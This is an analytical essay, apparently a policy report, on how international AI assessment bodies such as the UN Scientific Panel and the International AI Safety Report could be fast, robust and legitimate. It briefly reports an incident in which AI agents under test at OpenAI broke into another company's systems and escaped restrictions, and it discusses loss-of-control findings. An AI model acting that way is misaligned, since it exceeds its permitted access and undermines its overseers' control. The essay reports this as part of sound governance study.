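| Government approval of findings | A council of 40 states, by two-thirds majority | None proposed | None |
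| Industry ties | None on the committee; limited in working groups | An ethics committee examines conflicts during selection | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Between annual reports | Regular working group reports and updates; ad hoc reports | Rapid briefings and several other series | Thematic briefs |
| Review | The committee comments on working group drafts | A Scientific Advisory Board | No known published procedure |
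| Funding | Not settled | Fixed annual UN funding | Donations |

Morse and colleagues wanted a council of states to approve the experts and the annual report, because governments that had approved a report would be more likely to publicise and use it. They rejected the IPCC's consensus rule as too slow for a yearly report. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds vote of the council (27 of 40 states).

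This would stop a single government from holding up a report, as one can at the IPCC. But the final report would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. And 27 states could replace a scientific finding over the experts' objections. The General Assembly avoided both dangers by giving governments no vote on the text, but it also gave up the commitment governments make when they approve a report.

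Morse and colleagues proposed barring anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main committee, to protect the experts' credibility. Each working group could still include up to three people with outside ties, and an industry council would meet the committee regularly, because companies know the most about their own systems. Under these rules, the four Panel members from technology companies could have joined working groups but not the committee. This seems a better balance than admitting them on the same terms as everyone else.

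To speed up publication, they proposed releasing working group reports twice, first as preliminary drafts and then in final form after the main committee had commented. They also wanted reports to include every credible position, so that experts would not have to agree on everything before publishing. Somebody would still have to decide which positions were credible, and a determined minority could demand more space than its evidence justified.

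Dignum and colleagues proposed replacing members in stages to bring in new ideas without losing experience. If the UN replaced ten of the 40 members every two years, 30 would always remain to train the newcomers. They also wanted fixed UN funding, so that the Panel would not depend on particular donors, and a separate board to review its work.

Their plan would also have taken the Panel beyond scientific assessment, by having it recommend policies, audit safety and settle disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination. A panel that had ruled against a company would find it hard to assess evidence about that company impartially. They also proposed quarterly guides to good practice on top of annual reports, thematic studies and rapid briefings, which is a lot of work for 35 to 50 experts and a small secretariat.

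The UN set up a panel of about the size that Dignum and colleagues suggested, but without the rotation or the fixed funding. Adding them would probably need action by UN member states. But because the Panel writes its own rules, it could itself introduce signed dissents, preliminary drafts and an outside review board.

### An illustration: three levels of review

A review body that publishes some kinds of documents faster than others could limit what each kind may claim. The rule below is an example for a 40-member panel, and no existing body has adopted it.

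| | Two-week note | Two-month brief | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May claim | What happened, who reported it and which earlier findings are now in doubt | What the evidence on one subject shows, and how confident members are | How strong the evidence is across the field, and what has changed in a year |
| Must leave out | Causes, trends and probabilities | General conclusions from a single case | Policy recommendations |
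| Who checks it | Two members who did not write it and one outside specialist | Five outside reviewers, including one who doubts the main finding | Experts and governments, in two rounds, with published replies |
| Approval | Goes out unless ten members object within two days | 27 of 40 members, with signed dissents | 27 of 40 members, with signed dissents |
| What happens next | Lapses after three months unless a brief replaces it | Members recheck it for the annual report | The next edition replaces it |

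Nobody with a financial tie to a company would write or check a note or brief about it. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not comment on the conclusions. Each document would state its level on the first page, so that a journalist or minister would not mistake a two-week note for a full assessment.

The Hugging Face incident shows how this might work. In early August, the UN Panel could have published a note saying that AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. The note would have named the companies as its source and cited the Preliminary Report's findings on agents. It would not have given a cause, so the Panel would have had nothing to retract when OpenAI later changed its explanation.

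The two-month rule would have applied to the September brief. The Panel could still have described the incident as misalignment, but one of the five reviewers would have been someone who, like Tucker and colleagues, thought corporate conduct explained it better. The sentence about safeguards "unravelling" in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) makes a claim about safeguards in general, so members would have had to support it with the wider research they reviewed or leave it for the annual report.

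The main drawback is that governments sometimes need to know the likely cause of an incident within two weeks. The rule could allow an exception when delay might be dangerous, letting 27 members vote to add a provisional explanation to a note, along with a statement of what evidence would disprove it.

The extra reviewing would be manageable. Six notes and two briefs a year would need 16 outside reviews, six for the notes and ten for the briefs. A body could recruit 30 or 40 specialists in advance, check them for conflicts of interest once a year and pay them to be available at short notice. It would need a larger pool than 16 reviews would otherwise require, because an incident at one large AI company could disqualify many of the people who best understand the incident.

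## How can the robustness of a fast assessment be judged?

An assessment is robust if its findings survive checking, new data and a different choice of experts or methods. Reviewing drafts makes this more likely, but outsiders rarely see the reviews. When Bengio and colleagues launched the first Key Update in 2025, they told policymakers that it maintained the full report's "high standards". Readers can test a statement like that in five ways:

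| Test | How to apply it | When it becomes useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Follow a sample of claims back to the data | On publication day |
| Repetition | Have another team answer the same question | Within months |
| Calibration | Compare stated confidence with what happened | After a year or more |
| Reversal | Count the findings that later editions withdrew, and find out why | At the next edition |
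| Correction | Measure the time between an error report and a posted correction | At the first known error |

A reversal counts against an assessment only if the evidence available when it was written pointed to a different finding. For example, a statement about the best model of December 2025 was not a mistake just because a company released a better one in March. If a body never reverses a finding, its findings may be too vague to be proven wrong.

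### Tracing a claim to its evidence

In the IPCC's instructions on uncertainty, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to give a "traceable account" of each key finding. This account describes the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. It also explains why the authors believed a source, whereas a footnote only identifies it.

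In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues help readers identify industry sources by putting an asterisk beside each reference that a for-profit AI company published, or whose authors mostly work for one. Some asterisks are missing. Google and its sister companies employed most of the researchers who wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and the paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, but neither paper is marked. Neither omission affects a finding about risk, but a reader should check a sample of the marks before relying on them.

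A report can also attribute a claim in one section and omit the attribution in another. In their list of recent developments, Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies as the source of the evidence that attackers use AI. Their executive summary states without attribution that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using AI in their operations. The statement is probably true, but a minister who reads only the summary won't learn that the evidence came from AI companies.

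A claim can cite a real source and still overstate what the source shows. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers for gaps between their claims about AI capabilities and their evidence. It proposes that researchers report which version of a model they tested and which prompts, tools and settings they used. Results from asking an old model one plain question per patient can't support a general claim about what "AI" can do in medicine. An assessment that repeats such a claim without naming the model passes the error on to governments.

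### The IPCC's two scales

One of the two ways the IPCC describes certainty is confidence, a judgement about whether a finding is valid. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and the agreement is low, they report those ratings and assign no confidence level.

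Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a defined range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Experts can have high confidence that an event is very unlikely, so "high confidence" does not mean a high probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to state a likelihood only when their confidence in it is high or very high.

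The IPCC introduced these common rules partly because its own teams had been inconsistent. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the physical-science group had mostly used likelihood in the previous assessment, while the impacts group had combined likelihood and confidence. A reader comparing the two reports could easily mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in certainty.

Even defined terms can leave readers with different impressions of a risk. "Likely" covers anything from two chances in three to near certainty, and there is evidence that readers interpret such words differently when the consequences seem worse. People also react more negatively to a risk described as a 10% chance of dying than to the same risk described as a 90% chance of surviving.

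The AI assessments mostly express uncertainty in ordinary words. Bengio and colleagues write, for example, that adoption "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but a reader can't tell whether this means a 60% or a 95% chance. They discuss the future in a more structured way, using forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to faster progress. They consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Because they assign no probabilities to these three paths, no outcome could prove them wrong, though this may be an honest summary of what experts know.

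The UN Panel's "broad consensus" applies to its whole report, so readers can't tell which findings its members consider strong. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel in July to use calibrated language, in which words such as "likely" have agreed meanings. The Panel could adopt the IPCC's terms without slowing its work much. Getting 40 people from different disciplines to apply them in the same way would be harder.

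Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay too close to earlier versions. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. This takes little time, so it would suit a brief, and it would give the body a record of how much its members disagreed before they settled on a text.

### What faster reviews miss

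The best evidence on whether another team would reach the same finding comes from medicine. A full systematic review takes 67 weeks on average from registration to publication, so health agencies often commission rapid reviews. Reviewers save time by searching fewer databases, leaving out older or foreign-language studies, or having one person screen studies instead of the usual two.

The comparisons below come from *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019), *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* and *A scoping review of rapid review methods*.

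| What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Rapid and full assessments of 21 medicines or technologies by two British agencies | Similar main conclusions in 20 |
| 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews on the same topics | Important differences in two |
| Six rapid reports and their later peer-reviewed versions | A different conclusion in one |
| 60 Cochrane reviews, reanalysed as if reviewers had searched less | Conclusions likely to change in 8% to 27%, depending on the search |

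In the direct comparisons, rapid and full reviews therefore disagree in roughly one case in ten. But these comparisons are few and small, and their topics were not chosen at random. *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence* calls research on the question "extremely limited". Some of the disagreements are complete reversals. One rapid review concluded that potato peel was an effective treatment for burns, while another group's full review, whose searches covered the same dates, concluded that it was not.

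Marshall and colleagues used simulation to avoid the problem of small samples. They took 2,512 Cochrane reviews containing 16,088 studies, removed the studies that a given shortcut would have missed, and recalculated each review's main result. Searching only PubMed, the largest free medical database, affected the results least. With this shortcut, the estimated effect changed by at least 5%, or could not be calculated for lack of data, in 19% of reviews, and it changed by 20% or more in about 10%. Limiting the search to the preceding five years was far worse and left 48% of reviews with no studies. Relying on the largest trial alone changed the estimate by 30% or more in about a third of reviews.

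None of the shortcuts pushed results consistently in one direction, which is more reassuring for someone who reads many rapid reviews than for someone who has to act on one. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, who would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer in return for speed. The PubMed shortcut comes close to that limit, and the simulation favours it by assuming that reviewers would find every relevant study in the database.

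Rapid reviewers also tend to describe their methods in much less detail, so a reader may be unable to tell which shortcuts they took. An AI brief could list the sources searched, the dates covered and the kinds of evidence left out in half a page. Searching only recent work is reasonable when the question is what the newest models can do, but it is much riskier for questions about employment or fraud, where the best study may be three years old.

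The full review used as the standard for comparison can also be wrong, so when a rapid review reaches a different conclusion, researchers still have to find out which team made the mistake.

### How often preprints changed

Fast assessments depend on preprints, and COVID-19 let researchers track what happened to many of them. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 preprints of randomised trials posted in 2021. Journals later published 119 of them. In 65 of those (55%), the outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed between the two versions, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

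*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* examined 139 studies with several preprint versions, a preprint and a journal article, or both, and its results are less reassuring. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24% of the studies. In 21%, there was an important change in the results, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least 10% or crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

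The 2% and 24% figures for changed conclusions measure different things. The 2% figure covers only randomised trials, which usually have a preregistered plan, while the 24% figure includes observational studies and changes between preprint versions. An abstract's emphasis can also change while the main conclusion stays the same. A third of the changes in results came with a change in sample size, which suggests that some authors posted early data and then added patients. The 2% figure also leaves out the 33 preprints that no journal had published, which may have been weaker.

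AI evaluations probably resemble the second group more closely. Researchers rarely register a plan for them and often add new models to a paper after posting it. A body that relies on a preprint should therefore cite the exact version and check for a newer one before each publication. If a finding depends on a single preprint, the body should say so beside the finding.

### When the measurements change

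Peer review would not catch every problem, because even the people who run AI tests revise their own published results. In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). In June, it gave three values for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider them robust.

A 20% cut equals about 1.3 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Whether the cut matters depends on the finding. If a brief reports a horizon of nine hours and concludes that agents can complete an eight-hour task half the time, the corrected horizon is 7.2 hours and the conclusion is false. A finding that horizons grew eightfold in a year would still largely hold, since the corrected growth would be more than sixfold.

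The tests themselves can contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version of the mathematics benchmark, released on 12 June, that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Nineteen days later, the UN Panel reported, using data from before the correction, that the leading score had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Safety Report had used a different starting point, about 10% at the start of 2025. Both figures could be right if they come from different runs or dates, but a rise to 88% is almost ninefold from 10% and less than fivefold from 19%.

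SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming, had some errors that lowered models' scores and others that raised them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores. A reader can't correct for both effects without knowing the size of each.

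A model can also get two different scores on the same test that are both correct. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize Foundation published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and uses the lower one for comparison with other models. The higher score may be a better guide to what a company could achieve with the model, so a brief that reported only one of them would be misleading, even though the score was correct.

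An update issued within weeks will often come out before testers have corrected their results. Its writers can still choose findings that would hold after a correction of typical size, and mark those that would not. They should print the test's version and settings next to each score, and set a date, perhaps three months later, to check whether the testers have revised anything. A second test of the same ability gives more protection than another month of editing, provided the two tests don't share a flaw.

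### The Himalayan glacier error

Slow review doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In 2007, after years of drafting and two rounds of review, the IPCC said in its report on climate impacts that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a news magazine. Large glaciers cannot melt that fast. The IPCC acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

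Anyone applying the tracing test could have found the error by following the citation back two steps. The error also shows how a strong likelihood term can make weak evidence look solid. Time alone did not help, because nobody with the authority to change the text traced the citation.

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, then examined the IPCC's procedures. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), it judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the authors had not adequately addressed some reviewers' comments on the glacier passage. It recommended that review editors make sure authors respond to the most important comments. It also recommended that authors clearly flag sources that had not been peer-reviewed, use probabilities only where the evidence was sufficient, and explain how they arrived at those probabilities. The traceable accounts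 that Mastrandrea and colleagues asked for later that year were part of the IPCC's response.

The Council also proposed an executive committee that could act between the IPCC's plenary meetings, partly so that the IPCC could respond to errors more quickly. An AI assessment body needs such a committee even more, because its errors can spread to later reports sooner.

Most of these recommendations take little time. Two people might need a few days to check the 20 most important claims in a brief against their original sources. A fast assessment that does this could be more reliable on those claims than a slow one that doesn't, although it would still be more likely to miss studies.

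### Evidence from AI developers

The hardest evidence to check comes from the companies whose products are under assessment. The United Nations report notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they define those thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. Companies can also influence an assessment as reviewers. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that reviewed their report. These reviewers can catch technical errors that others would miss, but readers can't see which passages changed at their request.

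An assessment body can't do without developers' evidence, and it can't apply a fixed discount, since companies may exaggerate risks as well as play them down. It makes more sense to limit what each kind of evidence can support by itself:

| Evidence from a developer | What it can support alone | What would support a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Records of a failure | The model did this at least once | Outside tests of how often it happens |
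| A benchmark score | The model reached this score with these settings | An independent run on a common harness |
| A test of safeguards | The company's testers did not get past them | Attacks by outsiders who choose their own methods |
| Usage data | How people use this company's product | Comparable data from other companies |

The IPCC's definition of robust evidence is useful here because it requires several consistent and independent lines of evidence. Five system cards from one company count as one line. Two outside studies may also count as one if both teams relied on the same data from the developer, even though neither study would get an asterisk in the Safety Report's reference list.

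Writers can then remove all developer-produced evidence and see which findings are still supported. Those findings do not depend on the companies' word. The writers may still publish the others, but with lower confidence and a note explaining why. An outsider could already start doing this for the 2026 Safety Report by using the asterisks.

Better access would help more than any weighting scheme. Jackson and colleagues argue for independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. With tiered disclosure, a regulator could see the full records, accredited reviewers could see most of them, and the public could get a summary. Jackson and colleagues also find no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, so for a numerical estimate it would be worth having two teams use different methods on the same evidence. The gap between their answers would show how much the result depends on the choice of method.

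### Scoring a report a year later

Forecasters already check their own record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a group's median forecasts with the results. The group was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. The results that an auditor scores forecasts against can also change. After publication, Epoch AI raised the outcome for a computer-use test from 66.3% to 72.6% and disclosed the change in a visible note.

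*Predictions*, from the State of AI Report, grades the forecasts that this investor-run annual report made a year earlier. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later it graded the prediction a miss, but it has since come true. A one-year deadline is fair for a dated forecast, but an auditor should check the claim again later to see whether it was wrong or just early.

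Nobody seems to have published an audit like this for the 2025 or 2026 International AI Safety Report, though it would not be difficult. People who had no part in the report would draw 50 claims at random from its summary and chapters. Two of them would independently score each claim against evidence from the following year and publish their disagreements. They would also record whether the results of each preprint the report cited had changed, as *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* did for preprints cited in four leading medical journals.

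In the small trial below, we score five claims from the February 2026 report using evidence from the ten months that followed. The claims are not a random sample.

| Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week | True but out of date | The UN Panel's figure in July was over a billion |
| Agents can reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks | True but probably too low | METR and OpenAI reported success on much longer tasks, though at lower reliability |
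| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Disputed | Agents escaped OpenAI's restrictions, but the report's definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control |
| Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers | Still supported | The UN Panel reported losses among young American workers and almost no effect in Denmark |
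| Progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate | Impossible to score | Every outcome fits |

None of the five claims was clearly wrong, but only one remained both testable and current. The claim about loss of control is the most important for policy, and its score depends on a definition that many readers of the summary will have missed.

If an assessment used the IPCC's terms, auditors could also check its calibration. If it called 30 claims "likely", meaning that each had at least a 66% chance of being true, about 20 or more should turn out to be true. If only 14 did, the writers were probably overconfident, because even at 66% per claim, 14 or fewer would be true only about 2% of the time. If all 30 were true, the writers could probably have used a stronger term for many of them.

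That calculation assumes that the claims succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. One unexpected jump in capabilities could overturn ten claims at once. Auditors should therefore group related claims and avoid drawing strong conclusions from a single year's scores. The UN Panel could start by scoring the claims in its Preliminary Report and publish the scores alongside its first comprehensive report in 2027.

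## What makes an assessment legitimate, and can one body be both fast and representative?

An assessment is legitimate if its intended readers accept that its authors worked fairly and were entitled to do the work. The same report can therefore be legitimate to readers in Brussels but not to those in Washington. Governments may ignore even a finding that passes every robustness test because they think the wrong people wrote it or that nobody listened to their objections, and scoring its claims a year later won't resolve these doubts.

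### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three qualities that help research influence decisions. Information is salient, or relevant, when it bears on a decision somebody has to make. It is credible when the evidence and arguments are technically sound. It is legitimate when the people who produced it treated different interests and views fairly.

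Improving one of these qualities often weakens another. Line-by-line approval makes a report more legitimate to the governments that take part, but it takes time, so the evidence is older and less relevant by the time the report is published. Scientists may also suspect that delegates softened the findings. Barring anyone who works for an AI company would reassure people who distrust the industry, but it would also exclude some of the few people with inside knowledge of the newest systems.

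Cash and colleagues recommend managing the boundary between experts and decision-makers through communication, translation and mediation. The UN Panel communicates by updating the General Assembly, and it translates in the literal sense by publishing its summary in six languages. There is less evidence of mediation, since the Panel does not appear to have published a procedure for handling disagreement.

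Relevance also depends on the reader. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Panel's first brief happened to cover loss of control, a safety subject, and its second covered capacity-building. If the Panel had had time for only one of these briefs, it would have left out a subject that some groups ranked first.

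Bommasani defines legitimacy and credibility differently. He calls a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join, and a consensus credible if it comes from such a process, rests on evidence and is free of outside pressure. Neither definition requires acceptance by governments. People using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether an assessment body is legitimate even if they agree on all the facts about it.

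### Four sources of legitimacy

Governments are more likely to accept findings from a body they helped to shape. Oweke argues that they grant legitimacy to institutions that respond to their priorities, reflect varied national conditions and understand the politics of policymaking. During the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a role in guiding the Panel, but they got less than they wanted. When the General Assembly founded the Panel in August 2025, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. He said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

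European governments put scientific independence first. In February 2026, Cyprus said on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries that the Panel's excellence and independence would be "essential to its legitimacy". The argument is that if governments can edit findings, readers have to wonder whether they did. Independence from technology companies was less contentious. Oweke explains that industry funds much of AI research and steers it towards commercial uses, leaving its effects on society under-studied.

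Independence from governments is only a partial defence of an assessment's legitimacy, because scientists can hold political assumptions that no government pressed on them. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" cannot take the politics out of questions such as how a country should attract investment or build computing capacity. Answering such questions requires deciding what counts as an opportunity and what counts as a risk. McNeil thinks the Panel shares a long-standing UN assumption that AI will and should spread everywhere, which leaves only the question of how more countries can take part.

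Other governments look first at who the members are. Mexico's representative praised the "solid balance" of disciplines and regions among the Panel's members, and Iran's said the voice of developing countries must be heard. Wide membership also has scientific advantages. A researcher who works in a language that AI models handle badly is more likely to notice the problem and to know about local studies.

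The fourth source is open procedure. Britain's representative asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. Openness matters most to readers who dislike a conclusion, because it lets them check whether the authors considered the evidence for their own view. But openness takes staff time, and members may speak less frankly if they expect their remarks to be published.

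Few governments rely on a single source. The British statement also mentioned independence, rigour and diverse perspectives. The goals conflict when time is short or there are only 40 seats.

### Who sits on the UN Panel

The UN took applications for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and about one applicant in 65 got a seat. According to the panel, the selectors judged candidates on expertise and then balanced disciplines, regions and gender, giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions.

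Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* calls this an "independent review". The review was independent of governments, but the three bodies also supply staff for the Panel's secretariat. Their involvement is odd because governments had wanted to keep the UN's competing agencies at a distance from the Panel.

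Members' nationalities are a poor guide to where they work. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two members as American and eight with posts at American universities. Eight members are nationals of African countries, and at least four of them are professors in Europe or North America. Researchers who have moved abroad often keep close ties with home and may understand both settings better than colleagues who know only one. But the limit of two members per nationality does not stop a few countries' universities from strongly influencing how members think.

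The same list names the four members who work for American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. None of them is American. Tadesse's case shows that two sources of legitimacy can conflict. A rule against company employees would have excluded him, though he is Ethiopian and one of the members who actually work in Africa.

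Counting only those four also understates the Panel's commercial ties. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before he moved to a research laboratory. These ties differ greatly in kind, and some are in the past. A rule that covered only employees of American firms would miss all three.

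The Panel's members are less varied by discipline than by country. A large majority are computer scientists or AI researchers. The published biographies include a philosopher, a journalist and a specialist in children's rights, but they describe only one member as an economist, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC. The Panel assesses effects on employment and growth every year, so it will have to get much of its economic expertise from outside.

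### The vote on the members

In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Newsday reported that the Assembly had voted "overwhelmingly" in favour, which is true of the states that voted. The 117 were 61% of the Assembly's 193 members, because 72 states cast no recorded vote. Those 72 should not be counted as opponents, since some may have been absent and states that owe the UN two years of dues lose their vote.

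The American representative said her government strongly objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

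The part about regulation is weak because the Panel has no power to regulate. The part about competence is harder to answer because it concerns whether the UN is entitled to assess AI at all, which neither better disclosure nor different members would settle. But six months earlier, the United States had let the Assembly create the Panel by consensus. Its delegates were willing to object at that meeting, since they demanded a vote on an unrelated text.

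Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but abstained because of "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including the state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39. Separate votes would have let states object to individual nominees, but they would also have let large blocs remove scientists for political reasons. A single list was probably the safer choice, provided somebody other than the Assembly examines conflicts of interest properly.

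### The argument about independence

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of either industry or states. On states, they noted that the General Assembly appoints the Panel's members and that the Panel's reports must be ready for a political meeting whose date it doesn't control. They also noted that it was unclear whether governments could filter the findings as they do at the IPCC.

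The UN had already partly answered the last point in its FAQ, written before the July meeting, which states that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The schedule remains a fair concern because it can force members to publish before they have finished arguing.

Tucker and colleagues' argument about industry covers funding as well as membership. The Panel warns that a few rich countries and companies hold too much power over AI, yet three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth paid for its report. Tucker and colleagues call this awkward but say it is not evidence of capture. Funding by poorer countries would look better, but they have less to spend, so the realistic alternatives are a common fund or the UN's regular budget. Using the regular budget would expose the Panel to the budget politics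 of an organisation whose largest member voted against it.

They also think the Panel dwelt on the failings of largely untested governance frameworks when it could have built on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, China's binding rules on generative AI and the Council of Europe's convention. They argue that dismissing existing rules encourages governments to improvise, and cite an American export-control order in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the Panel's report, so the report can't have caused it, but the order is an example of governing by discretion.

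The Panel's other stated safeguards, that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, give little assurance to outsiders who can't see the disclosures or find out how they were handled. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside, as well as published meeting summaries and replies to expert comments. They assign the work on interests and funding to member states and the UN Secretariat, and the rest to the Panel. This gives the Panel too little responsibility, since its members could publish their own declarations now without anyone's permission. In September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, Ahmed reported, which strengthens the case for publishing the declarations.

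### Which governments support the International AI Safety Report?

The Safety Report's chair is responsible for its text, and governments nominate people to advise him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, China, the EU, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya and Mexico. The advisers gave "technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy. A government can therefore back the report without agreeing to any sentence in it, which is a much smaller commitment than approving an IPCC summary.

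The United States declined to make even that commitment, though it had supported the 2025 edition, which named the Department of Commerce. Bengio said American officials commented on earlier versions of the 2026 report but would not sign the final one. The department did not explain why. The officials may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

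The loss did the science little damage. Several American companies still reviewed the report, and the chair didn't need any government's signature to publish. But most of the leading AI developers are American, and the government with the most direct authority over them can now say it never accepted the findings. Bengio said that the greater the consensus around the world, the better.

The American position also limits what we can learn by comparing the two bodies' designs. The United States withheld support from both within about two weeks, although one is led by a scientist and began outside the UN with a small group of governments, while the other is a UN panel that the whole membership created. If the American reasons were general, no change to membership or procedure would have won US support, and designers should not weaken a panel's independence in the hope of winning it.

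China supports both assessments and is also building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Participants in the discussion they describe saw no Western signatories and few African ones. The organization is meant for cooperation on innovation and does not assess evidence, but it gives governments another place to go if they feel the UN process ignores them.

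### The case for two bodies

In 2024, before the UN Panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once. Including governments means giving nearly 200 of them time to read, comment and bargain, but working fast requires a small group with authority to finish. Rigour and consultation also take up the same experts' time. A body that promises all three will fall short on at least one, and its readers may not know which.

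They therefore proposed two reports: one that the UN would produce every few years with member states closely involved, and a separate one that scientists would produce every year. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a shorter version of the proposal, the UN would use its ability to bring governments together and take on the broad policy questions. The scientists would concentrate on extreme risks from powerful AI systems, and their work would feed into the UN's.

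Governments built something else:

| | Proposed in 2024 | In place by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN report | Every few years, with member states involved | Every year, with no government approval |
| Scientists' report | Every year, on extreme risks | About every year, on emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Division of subjects | Broad questions for the UN, extreme risks for scientists | Large overlap |
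| Link between them | The scientists' report feeds the UN's | The UN Panel cites the Safety Report, and Bengio helps lead both |

Scientists have now produced two fast reports, but governments have not produced a slow one. The duplication has some value. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw international forums converging on the same issues, partly because both reports cover job losses, biological risks and threats to personal autonomy. But the reports' agreement is less impressive than it would be if separate teams had written them, since they share a leader and many sources.

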